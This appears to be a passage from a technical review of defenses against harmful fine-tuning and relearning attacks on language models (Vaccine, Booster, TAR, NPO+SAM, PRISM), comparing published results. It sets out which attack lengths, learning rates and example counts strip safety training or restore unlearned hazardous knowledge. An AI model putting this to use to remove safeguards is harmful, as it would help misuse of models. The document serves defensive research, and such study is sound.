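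| Peak memory in safety training | 33.8 GB | 34.3 GB | 23.5 GB |

T-Vaccine can run on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Its accuracy on the reviews averaged 92.0%, compared with 91.6% for Vaccine and 94.4% for ordinary training.

These models started out much safer than those in the original Vaccine experiments, so this is a better test of whether the method protects good behavior. Vaccine did much better than in those experiments, with a gain of 26 points at 20% harmful data. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, it cut the harmful score from 69.7% to 34.3%, and T-Vaccine cut it to 18.0%. On Qwen2-7B, the choice of method hardly mattered because ordinary training already kept the score at 2.6%.

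T-Vaccine's advantage over Vaccine is harder to interpret because T-Vaccine uses harmful examples that Vaccine does not need, and at each step it freezes most layers as well as leaving them undisturbed. Its harmful score also varied erratically with ρ, from 15.0% at ρ = 3 to 19.8% at ρ = 4, 10.6% at ρ = 5 and 16.6% at ρ = 6. If this variation is due to chance, then chance can shift the score by about as much as T-Vaccine's average lead of 8 points over Vaccine.

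### The 2026 re-test

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares some authors with Antibody, compares Vaccine with a new defense that combines a flat harmful loss with uneven curvature. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with six different shares of harmful data and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Harmful share of customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
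|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05% | 1.29% |
| 5% | 10.68% | 7.15% |
| 10% | 15.59% | 13.07% |
| 15% | 19.06% | 19.55% |
| 20% | 23.94% | 23.60% |
| 25% | 27.85% | 29.33% |
| Average | 16.53% | 15.67% |

Vaccine's average advantage was less than one point. It helped a little when at most a tenth of the data was harmful and not at all beyond that. With 20% harmful data, Nguyen and colleagues also tried three models on three tasks, and Vaccine did worse than ordinary training in six of the nine combinations:

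| Model | Task | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Film reviews (SST2) | 36.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | News topics (AGNEWS) | 34.6% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Math (GSM8K) | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Film reviews (SST2) | 40.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | News topics (AGNEWS) | 39.9% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Math (GSM8K) | 32.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Film reviews (SST2) | 33.9% | 29.8% |
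| Qwen2-7B | News topics (AGNEWS) | 31.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Math (GSM8K) | 14.5% | 18.2% |

They also attacked Vaccine in the open-weight setting, using only harmful examples and a single seed. At a learning rate of 0.00001, its harmful score was 1.6% after 5 passes over the data, 30.0% after 20 and 59.4% after 100. Raising the learning rate to 0.0001 increased the score after 5 passes to 54.4%. After 100 passes, Vaccine had the highest harmful score of the five defenses they compared. The tests did not include a model with ordinary safety training, so they do not show how much of the resistance to the weakest attacks came from Vaccine.

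### Why the results differ

The customer's task cannot explain the whole gap. Vaccine's smallest gain in the original paper was on GSM8K, but Liu and colleagues found a large gain on the same task and base model. The biggest difference between their test and the re-test is the undefended model's harmful score. With 10% harmful data, the score after ordinary safety training was 69.7% in the T-Vaccine paper but only 15.6% in the re-test, so Vaccine could lower it much less there.

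Part of that difference may come from a weaker attack. Both papers used 1,000 customer examples, 20 passes and the same learning rate, but Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 16, which gives 1,250 updates, while Liu and colleagues used batches of 10, which gives 2,000. The re-test also set the LoRA rank to 32 instead of 8 and kept the same scaling constant. Standard LoRA code divides that constant by the rank, so the same matrices B and A change the weights only a quarter as much. A weaker attack could explain a smaller benefit, but not why Vaccine made several models less safe than ordinary training did.

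Overlapping data is another possibility. Nguyen and colleagues found that the datasets earlier work used for safety training, the attack and the final evaluation shared examples, so they built three separate sets. Overlap could inflate Vaccine's results in particular, because Vaccine trains the model to keep its answers to the safety examples. If some of those prompts reappear in the evaluation, the defense looks more general than it is. The results for different values of ρ also suggest this, since a much lower loss on the safety examples brought no improvement on new prompts.

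The re-test's safety-training settings may have suited Vaccine poorly. Huang and colleagues warned that a smaller learning rate or a larger batch could leave the model stuck at a high training loss, and that Vaccine made this worse. The re-test used half their learning rate and about three times their batch size (twice for Gemma-2-9B). On Llama-2-7B, Vaccine's score of 1.29% after harmless fine-tuning suggests that the safety training worked. It may not have worked on Gemma-2-9B, where Vaccine did worst.

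The value of ρ is probably the most important unknown. Li and colleagues note that a poor choice can make the defense fail or destabilize training, and Vaccine had no clear benefit below ρ = 2 in its own tests. A value that suits one model may not suit another whose hidden states are larger or smaller. Batch size may matter too. If the formula's denominator covers the whole batch, ρ sets the combined size of the shifts across all examples, and with equal gradients each example shifts by ρ divided by the square root of the batch size. Moving from 5 to 16 examples would nearly halve each shift at the same ρ. Liu and colleagues ran Vaccine at ρ = 2, the value they took to be the best in the original paper, while Nguyen and colleagues do not report the value they used. None of the three papers reports tuning Vaccine's ρ separately for each model, so the re-test is good evidence that the method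 does not transfer easily, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned version would fail.

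## Can one simulated attack step stand in for a long attack?

Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning at every step of safety training, measures how much that step would lower the harmful loss, and penalizes the drop. Real attacks take hundreds or thousands of steps, so the defense depends on how well the first step predicts the later ones. In its original tests and in a re-test by the developers of a rival defense, Booster cut the average harmful score by about two thirds, but the protection weakened as attacks grew longer. Another method, TAR, simulates 64 steps at a time, which takes much more computation.

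### The penalty and its gradient

Huang and colleagues use two datasets, one that pairs harmful prompts with safe answers and one that pairs them with harmful answers. The first gives the alignment loss and the second gives the harmful loss. Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss at the current weights and u = g / ‖g‖ its direction. The objective is

minimize over w: L_align(w) + λ [L_harm(w) − L_harm(w − αu)]

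The bracketed term is how much the harmful loss falls when an attacker takes one step of length α in the direction of steepest descent. The weight λ sets how much that fall counts relative to ordinary safety training.

For a small step, the slope term of the earlier expansion gives L_harm(w − αu) ≈ L_harm(w) − α gᵀu. Since gᵀu = ‖g‖, the penalty is

L_harm(w) − L_harm(w − αu) ≈ α‖g‖

Penalizing the fall is therefore nearly the same as penalizing the length of the harmful gradient, as Nguyen and colleagues also show. The next term in the expansion is −½α² uᵀHu, so upward curvature along the attack direction lowers the penalty too.

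The exact gradient of the penalty is awkward to compute because the direction u itself changes with w, and that change involves the Hessian. Huang and colleagues treat the shift αu as fixed. If g′ is the harmful gradient at the shifted weights, the update becomes

w ← w − η [∇L_align(w) + λ(g − g′)]

For a small step, g − g′ is about αHu, which is exactly the gradient of α‖g‖, so the shortcut loses little. The omitted part grows with α² and as ‖g‖ shrinks, so it could matter once training has made the harmful gradient very small.

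A single weight w with harmful loss w² shows the effect. At w = 1 the gradient g is 2, and a step of length α = 0.1 moves w to 0.9. The loss falls from 1 to 0.81, a drop of 0.19, which is close to the estimate of 0.2. The gradient g′ at the shifted point is 1.8, so g − g′ = 0.2 and the update moves w toward zero, where the loss is flatter but also lower.

Something similar seems to happen in a real model. During 10,000 steps of ordinary safety training, the harmful loss of Llama2-7B rose from 1.58 to 3.92. With Booster it rose only to 1.74, while the alignment loss fell nearly as far as in ordinary training. The harmful loss in Booster's flat region is therefore not much higher than it was at the start of training.

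Booster computes three gradients at each training step, one on safe answers and two on harmful ones. Safety training took 1.86 hours with Booster, 1.06 hours with Vaccine, and 0.54 hours with ordinary training. Booster also used about 8.5 GB more memory than ordinary training.

### Results and the re-test

Huang and colleagues tested Booster on Llama2-7B with film reviews as the customer's task. Nguyen and colleagues included it in the re-test described earlier, which used GSM8K math problems. The table gives harmful scores.

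| Harmful share of customer's data | Original test, ordinary training | Original test, Booster | Re-test, ordinary training | Re-test, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.05% | 1.38% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 4.8% | 10.68% | 1.76% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 8.3% | 15.59% | 2.91% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 14.2% | 19.06% | 5.10% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 25.5% | 23.94% | 9.06% |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 27.85% | 13.49% |
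| Average | 33.58% | 10.94% | 16.53% | 5.62% |

The average falls by 67% in the original test and by 66% in the re-test, even though the re-test's attack did much less damage to the undefended model. Both averages include runs with clean data, where there is little harm to prevent. The benefit shrinks as the harmful share of the data grows. In the re-test, Booster removed about five sixths of the harmful answers when 5% of the data was harmful, but only about half when 25% was.

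In the re-test, Booster beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of model and task, while Vaccine beat it in only three. Booster's smallest improvement was on Gemma-2-9B with math problems, from 32.1% to 22.1%, and its largest was on Qwen2-7B with film reviews, from 33.9% to 4.0%. The researchers who ran the re-test were promoting a competing method of their own, so they had no reason to favor Booster.

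In the re-test, the model did better at the customer's task with Booster, averaging 16.2% accuracy on the math problems, compared with 11.3% with ordinary safety training. Huang and colleagues saw a similar gain and suggest that ordinary training overfits to refusals, making the model refuse even some harmless questions. In their test of Gemma2-9B before any customer fine-tuning, Booster lowered math accuracy by only 0.4 points.

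### How much longer an attack has to be

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues increased the number of customer examples while keeping the harmful share at 10%. They trained for 20 passes over the data in batches of ten, so each extra example lengthened the attack by two weight updates.

| Customer examples | Weight updates | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
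| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

The ordinary model reached a harmful score of about 34% after 2,000 updates, and the Booster model reached it after 4,000. By this measure, Booster roughly doubles the number of updates an attacker needs, which helps a provider much more than the developer of an open-weight model.

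Booster's weakest result in the original paper also came from the longest attack. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Huang and colleagues made 100 passes over 700 examples, for a total of 7,000 updates. Booster's harmful score was 36.7%, compared with 40.7% for ordinary training. The attack's length may not be the only cause, because the task also differs in other ways from classifying film reviews.

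Nguyen and colleagues attacked Booster with harmful examples alone, using a single seed. Its harmful score was 1.4% after 5 passes, 2.6% after 10, 24.3% after 20 and 48.8% after 50. With ten times the learning rate, it was 49.1% after 5 passes.

### The size of the simulated step

Booster has two settings that a developer must choose, the step size α and the weight λ. For small steps, the penalty depends only on their product, because λ times α‖g‖ is the whole term. If the approximation held everywhere, two runs with the same product would behave alike. Sorting Huang and colleagues' results by that product shows where it stops holding:

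| λ | α | λ × α | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 31.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.6% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 72.4% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 23.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 78.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 77.2% |

When the product of λ and the step size was about 2, a step of 0.1 gave a harmful score of 5.2%, while a step of 0.5 gave 72.4%, more than twice the score without any penalty. The longer step must have caused the failure, since the strength of the penalty was similar. Huang and colleagues suggest that a step this large makes training unstable or no longer resembles a real harmful update. A very large λ also makes the defense fail, probably because the model can no longer learn to refuse properly.

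Booster's simulated step of 0.1 covers very little of an attack. LoRA of rank 32 on two matrices in each layer of Llama2-7B would have about 17 million trainable weights. At a learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW's first step could move these weights a total distance of up to about 0.04. On this rough estimate, an attacker could cover a distance of 0.1 in three of 2,000 steps.

The simulation needs little harmful data. The score was 5.1% with 50 harmful examples and 2.3% with 100, but with 20 it was 54.0%, which is worse than ordinary training. The same experiment gave 4.0% with 5,000 examples, while the main results give 8.3% for what appear to be identical settings, so differences of a few points may be noise.

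Huang and colleagues found that the best settings vary between customer tasks. A provider has to choose the settings before it knows what customers will train on, so it cannot tune them for each task.

### A plateau with an edge

One step can mislead even when it measures the local slope perfectly. Suppose that a model has a single weight w, starts at w = 0, and has the harmful loss

L_harm = 11 − 0.01w, up to w = 0.1

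L_harm = 10.999 − 10(w − 0.1), beyond w = 0.1

The loss falls with a slope of 0.01 up to the edge and a slope of 10 after it. Within a check radius of 0.05, the loss falls by only 0.0005, so the model looks safe. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w by 0.001 per step, so it reaches the edge after 100 steps, and the loss has fallen by only 0.001. The next step past the edge moves w by 1 and lowers the loss by 10.

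Booster's training would not move this edge. The slope is 0.01 at both the current and the shifted weights, so g − g′ is zero and the penalty has no effect. A check with a radius of 0.15 would find a fall of about 0.5, a thousand times larger than before.

A longer step does not solve the problem in general, because a real attack can change direction. With two weights, a and b, the harmful loss might be

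L_harm = 11 − 0.01a − 10b × max(0, a − 0.1)

At a = b = 0, the downhill direction is only along a. A straight step of 0.5 in that direction lowers the loss by only 0.005 because b is still zero, but the slope along b is now 4. An attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, so the attack then moves downhill along b. To find that route, the defender has to recompute the gradient along the way too.

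It is less clear whether trained models have edges this sharp. Booster's harmful score jumped from 2.6% to 24.3% between 10 and 20 passes, which is consistent with a sharp edge. But a harmful score can rise abruptly while the loss falls steadily, because each answer changes from refusal to compliance at some threshold. Huang and colleagues found that harmful loss fell slowly over 2,000 steps, with no sudden drop.

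### Simulating many steps

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a defense that follows the attacker further. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has a safeguard. For unlearning, that safeguard pushes the hidden states for dangerous text toward fixed random vectors. TAR then trains with two nested loops:

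1. The inner loop copies the attacker. It fine-tunes the whole model for 64 steps with AdamW, usually on dangerous text.
2. At points along this path, the algorithm measures a "tamper-resistance loss" on separate data. This loss is low if the safeguard still works after the attack so far.
3. The outer loop returns to the weights from before the attack and updates them using the gradients collected along the path. A second loss preserves ordinary abilities by keeping the model's predictions accurate and its hidden states close to their earlier values on harmless text.

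In symbols, the objective is

minimize over w: λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(w)) + λ_retain × L_retain(w)

The average covers attacks with different data and learning rates. Like Booster, TAR treats the weight change made by the attack as fixed when it computes the gradient, so it doesn't have to differentiate through all 64 steps.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible after the simulated attack, the model's loss rose sharply during the first few attack steps but stayed low at later ones. Training had blocked the start of the attack but not the rest, even though the objective included the later steps. Huang and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to raise the harmful loss after one step, and their model ended up repeating a single word.

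For unlearning, TAR instead maximizes entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With this loss, the protection eventually covered the entire simulated attack. For refusals, TAR uses a loss that favors a refusal over a harmful answer after the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the unlearning version to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran up to 26 kinds of attack on it, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy on the WMDP questions after the attacks, where guessing would score 25%, and accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects before the attacks. Of the four other unlearning methods they tested, LLMU had the lowest WMDP accuracy after the attacks.

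| Domain | WMDP, original model | WMDP, LLMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | MMLU, original model | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Most of the protection on the biology questions came from the nested training. With the initial safeguard alone, accuracy after the attacks was 61.6%, compared with 35.2% after nested training with λ_TR set to 4. The protection also reduced general knowledge. Cutting λ_TR to 1 raised the MMLU score from 54.7% to 62.5% but weakened the protection, raising accuracy on the biology questions after attacks to 39.9%.

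TAR was much less successful at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, the TAR model had an average attack success rate of 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original model. Before this fine-tuning, the TAR model's rate was higher than the original's, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

### What a longer simulation gains

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then ran a 1,000-step attack on each. The attacker's loss always plateaued before dropping, and longer simulations produced higher, longer plateaus. This is direct evidence that a short simulation doesn't fully stand in for a long attack.

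The protection lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. Across five attacks that presented the data in different orders, the plateau held for 500 steps and then became unreliable, and some attacks broke through before step 1,000. These results correct the first version of the experiments, in which a software bug hid this variation by making the test attacks reuse data orders from training.

Simulating more steps does not guarantee getting past an edge. In the one-weight example, 64 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 cover only 0.064 and stop short of the edge. At a learning rate of 0.2, the attack reaches the edge after 50 steps, so the remaining steps reach the steep drop. Distance and direction matter as well as the number of steps.

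The kind of attack also matters. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that trained on harmless text and dangerous text in separate phases. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulation, the model's average accuracy on biology questions after two 500-step versions of the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can reduce a known weakness this way once someone has discovered it, but the final model was still less consistent against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the simulated range.

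### What it costs

For the unlearning experiments, TAR ran 750 outer steps, each with a 64-step simulated attack. That makes 48,000 attack steps on batches of 64 examples, or about three million single-example passes, not counting the defense's own gradients. Tamirisa and colleagues ran TAR on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. Booster's whole run needs about 300,000 such passes, and it trains only a LoRA adapter.

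The researchers saved some computation by treating every point on a 64-step path as the end of a shorter attack, so one path supplies attacks of many lengths. They also measured the tamper-resistance loss only at some points, for example every fourth step. Even so, they expect the amount of computation to be a problem for larger models.

TAR's running time depends heavily on the settings. Nguyen and colleagues trained their version of TAR on Llama-2-7B in 2.7 hours, compared with 5.7 hours for their own defense, although TAR needed more memory.

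For unlearning, NPO+SAM needs much less compute than TAR. It also simulates an attack with a single step, perturbing the weights in the direction that increases the forget loss. Nguyen and colleagues ran plain NPO for 250 steps. With SAM, that run would require about 500 gradients on the forget set, roughly a hundredth of the number of attack steps in TAR, so it could plausibly be much faster.

It is harder to establish that NPO+SAM, which needs less compute, protects as well as TAR. Fan and colleagues' relearning attacks made one pass over 20 to 60 examples, while a 500-step attack on TAR processes 32,000. Equal scores under the small attack would not show that NPO+SAM can withstand the large one.

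### Adding disturbed hidden states

Adding a different kind of perturbation can also cover what a single weight step misses. VaccineBooster computes the safety gradient with Vaccine's shifts added to the hidden states, adds Booster's term λ(g − g′), and then makes a single update. Each training step takes about four gradient computations.

Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B for three passes over the safety data with VaccineBooster or with one of its two parts, then fine-tuned each model on 500 harmful examples. All three models refused every test prompt before the attack. Afterwards they differed in how often they refused and in how harmful OpenAI's moderation tool rated their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

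| Defense | Moderation score (lower is safer) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |
| Vaccine part only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster part only | 0.401 | 50% |

A model can stop refusing and still give a vague or harmless answer, so refusals and moderation scores need not agree. Akram and colleagues suggest that disturbing hidden states mainly makes the content safer, while the simulated weight step mainly preserves explicit refusals. The claim about content has more support. When they raised the hidden-state disturbance from 2 to 4, the moderation score fell from 0.329 to 0.221, but changing λ had little effect on refusals.

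The experiment is too small to be conclusive. It used ten prompts, so the difference between 50% and 20% is five refusals versus two, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). A second run of VaccineBooster with the same settings had a refusal rate of 40% instead of 20%.

The default λ was also only 0.001, whereas the original Booster experiments used 5 with the same step size of 0.1. Huang and colleagues had found that even λ = 0.1 gave only a modest benefit, so the Booster-only model may have been close to one with ordinary safety training. Akram and colleagues did not test an undefended model for comparison.

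## Does sharpness-aware unlearning keep removed knowledge from coming back?

NPO+SAM, which applies SAM to the forget loss, slows relearning but does not prevent it. In its original tests, an attacker with 20 examples recovered much less hazardous biology knowledge from a model unlearned with SAM than from one unlearned without it, but 60 examples restored most of the knowledge in both. Some later methods, which also smooth hidden states or change the optimizer, do better. A rival explanation is that unlearning is fragile because it mostly changes the parts of the hidden states that are easiest to restore.

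### Negative preference optimization

The simplest way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which makes the text less and less likely and has no natural stopping point. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds one. For each text x in the forget set, it compares the model's current probability with that of the original model:

r = ln(p_now(x) / p_original(x))

The forget loss is the average over all forget texts of

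−(2/β) ln S(−βr)

where S(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon the loss levels off.

NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2S(βr). That factor is 1 at the start (r = 0) and shrinks toward zero as the text becomes less likely. If β = 0.05 and each token of a 100-token passage has lost one unit of log-probability, then r = −100 and the factor is about 0.013. The passage then adds almost nothing to the updates, which come mainly from passages whose probability has fallen less.

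### Relearning as a worst-case weight change

A relearning attack starts from the unlearned weights w and adds a change δ that makes the forgotten texts likely again. Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker's loss is the negative of the forget loss and that δ has a length of at most ρ. The defender then needs weights at which the forget loss stays low even after the attacker's best move:

minimize over w: max L_forget(w + δ) + λ L_retain(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

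This is SAM applied to the forget loss alone. The retain gradient still comes from the undisturbed weights.

Real attackers minimize the ordinary prediction loss, −ln p(x), instead of the negative of NPO's loss. For a single text, SAM's disturbance still moves the weights exactly as one attack step of length ρ on that text would, because the factor 2S(βr) changes only the length of NPO's gradient, and SAM rescales the gradient to length ρ.

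As in Booster, a small step amounts to a penalty on the length of a gradient. If g is the gradient of the forget loss and v = g / ‖g‖ is its direction, then

L_forget(w + ρv) ≈ L_forget(w) + ρ‖g‖

The derivative of ‖g‖ is Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction. Fan and colleagues conclude that training drives Hv toward zero and so reduces curvature, but this does not strictly follow. If we leave out the retain loss, training settles where g + ρHv = 0, so Hv is small only if g is too. Hv also describes curvature in only one direction, and the loss could remain sharply curved in others.

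NPO's loss can also flatten while the attacker's loss stays steep. For the 100-token passage above, the attacker's gradient would be about 75 times as long as NPO's.

Fan and colleagues did examine the attacker's loss, by plotting the prediction loss on the forget set around each unlearned model. The loss changed sharply at the NPO model's weights, but the surface was much smoother with SAM. However, they moved the weights along two random directions. In a model with seven billion weights, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one an attacker follows.

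### Four other ways to smooth the forget loss

If smoothness is what protects the model, other smoothing techniques should help too. Fan and colleagues tried four:

- Random smoothing replaces the worst disturbance with an average over random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution, using three draws per step. For small disturbances with standard deviation s, this adds about ½s² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so it penalizes average curvature.
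- A gradient penalty adds ρ‖g‖ to the forget loss directly.
- A curvature penalty adds γ‖∇L_forget(w + μv) − ∇L_forget(w)‖, which measures how much the gradient changes over a short step of length μ. The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Weight averaging leaves the loss alone and averages the weights from several points late in training. In these experiments, it began at step 100 and added a new set of weights every five steps.

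### Small attacks on hazardous biology

Fan and colleagues unlearned biosecurity texts from Zephyr-7B-beta, mostly in 125 steps, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They attacked each model with randomly chosen forget examples and averaged the results over five trials. Besides NPO, they tested GradDiff and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). GradDiff uses gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. RMU pushes the hidden states for dangerous text toward a random vector.

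The table shows unlearning effectiveness (UE) before and after the attacks, along with MMLU accuracy before them. A model that guesses at random has a UE of about 0.75.

| Method | MMLU | No attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 2 passes | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| NPO+SAM | 42% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
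| NPO + random smoothing | 41% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 43% | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 45% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GradDiff | 43% | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GradDiff+SAM | 46% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
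| RMU | 57% | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| RMU+SAM | 57% | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

SAM improved every method in every attack. After an attack with 20 examples, UE fell by 0.04 for NPO+SAM and by 0.17 for plain NPO. The gap was smaller after 60 examples, when the NPO+SAM model answered 55% of the biology questions correctly and the NPO model answered 63%.

SAM helped more when the attacker repeated a few examples than when the attacker used many different ones. Sixty examples used once and 20 examples used three times give the attacker the same amount of training, and plain NPO ended at 0.37 in both cases. NPO+SAM ended at 0.45 against the 60 examples and 0.59 against the 20 repeated ones.

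RMU gained the least from SAM. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU trains only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while the attacker can change all 32. Applying SAM's perturbations to layers 1 to 7 made RMU more robust than perturbing only the three trained layers.

Adding SAM to NPO lowered the MMLU score by two points, but NPO alone had already lowered it by much more. RMU scored 57%, 15 points more than NPO+SAM, so NPO+SAM is the most robust model in the table but also one of the least capable. In one published sample, the NPO+SAM model responded to a biology question by repeating the letter "n", even with no attack.

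These attacks are much smaller than those on TAR. SAM's radius here was 0.01, and by the earlier rough calculation, a single AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00001 could move seven billion weights about 0.8. Even a short attack can move the weights outside the region SAM trained on, so the benefit must come from flatness that extends beyond that region or from some other effect of the training. In a much longer relearning test on cybersecurity questions, NPO+SAM did no better than NPO.

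NPO+SAM also kept a higher UE than NPO after one pass over 60 examples of unrelated data, such as news articles, math problems or film reviews. That result is weak evidence of robustness against attackers who have the forgotten material. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared attacks that used forget data, retain data or both. Attacks using both recovered the most for every method, and they recovered most of the forgotten content from some models that had looked robust against retain data alone.

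### Copyrighted text and the choice of radius

Fan and colleagues also tested unlearning on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. One model had learned the Harry Potter books and another had learned BBC news articles. MUSE measures how well a model can reproduce passages (verbatim recall) and answer questions about them (factual recall).

On the news articles, relearning nearly restored verbatim recall with or without SAM. It rose from 0 to 56.6 for NPO and 51.5 for NPO+SAM, compared with 58.3 for the original model. On the books, the result depended on ρ:

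| ρ | Verbatim recall after attack | Factual recall after attack | Recall of retained material before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain NPO) | 67.5 | 45.3 | 34.7 |
| 0.001 | 70.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| 0.01 | 58.4 | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| 0.1 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 23.9 |

The original model scored 99.6, 58.3 and 67.0 on the three measures. Fan and colleagues chose a radius of 0.01 and explain that 0.1 keeps the model from forgetting properly. Their results suggest a different problem with 0.1, which is that the model recalled less of the material it was supposed to keep. At that radius, both kinds of recall on the books were still zero before the attack, and verbatim recall after it was the lowest of all.

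### Smoothing hidden states as well as weights

Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, found that NPO+SAM could push a model's recall of retained material nearly to zero if unlearning ran too long. Their method, PRISM, combines SAM with a defense in the hidden states and a safeguard for the retain set:

1. Before unlearning, PRISM trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden states at one layer and separates unwanted content from harmless content. The probe also trains on hidden states shifted in the direction that most increases its error, so small shifts are less likely to fool it.
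2. PRISM then freezes the probe and adds a term to the forget loss that rewards the model when the probe classifies forget examples as harmless.
3. It applies SAM to the combined forget loss.
4. It removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient. If the retain gradient is (1, 0) and the forget gradient is (−2, 3), the update uses (0, 3), which to a first approximation leaves the retain loss unchanged.

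PRISM adds the disturbances to the probe's inputs, whereas Vaccine adds them to the states that the language model passes between layers. The table shows relearning attacks on the Harry Potter model.

| Method | Verbatim recall, 100 steps | Factual recall, 100 steps | Retained recall, 50 steps | Retained recall, 100 steps | Seconds per unlearning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 20.6 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.5 |
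| NPO+SAM | 15.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 | 60.7 | 11.1 |
| PRISM | 6.8 | 33.0 | 46.6 | 63.2 | 11.2 |

PRISM did much better at keeping the model from reproducing passages, but factual recall returned to about the same level with all three methods. Factual recall matters more for dangerous knowledge, since an attacker does not need the original wording. In a variant of the attack with 100 examples, factual recall after 100 steps was slightly higher with PRISM (37.5) than with NPO+SAM (33.6).

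Yan and colleagues also removed PRISM's parts one at a time. Verbatim recall after 100 steps rose from 6.8 to 16.7 without SAM, to 11.1 without the probe, and to 15.7 without the gradient correction. Removing the correction also cut retained recall after 50 steps from 46.6 to 1.3. The correction therefore contributes about as much to robustness as SAM does, although it has nothing to do with flatness.

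### Cruder optimizers

Smoothing can also come from the optimizer. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, a paper that shares several authors with the NPO+SAM work, compared optimizers that use more or less information about the gradient. Sign-based optimizers keep only whether each entry of the update is positive or negative. Zeroth-order optimizers do not compute the gradient at all. They estimate it by measuring the loss at pairs of nearby points:

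estimated gradient = average of [L(w + μu) − L(w − μu)] / (2μ) × u, over several random directions u

On average, this estimate follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean of L over random disturbances of size μ. A zeroth-order optimizer therefore performs random smoothing as a side effect. It uses many disturbed points, while SAM uses one.

Lang and colleagues made models unlearn the Harry Potter books with several optimizers and then ran 100 relearning steps. The model trained with a zeroth-order optimizer recovered the least of what it had unlearned. Compressing the weights to four bits can also bring back forgotten text. Sign-based training helped against compression, but only occasionally against relearning.

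The zeroth-order model had forgotten less before the attack and had lost the most general usefulness. A damaged model may be slower to learn anything, so this model's low recovery is weak evidence that smoothness helps. Better evidence comes from a hybrid method that alternates equal blocks of Adam and zeroth-order steps, ending with a zeroth-order block. The hybrid forgot well, stayed useful, and resisted relearning better than SAM on both MUSE and WMDP, although the WMDP attacks again used only 40 examples.

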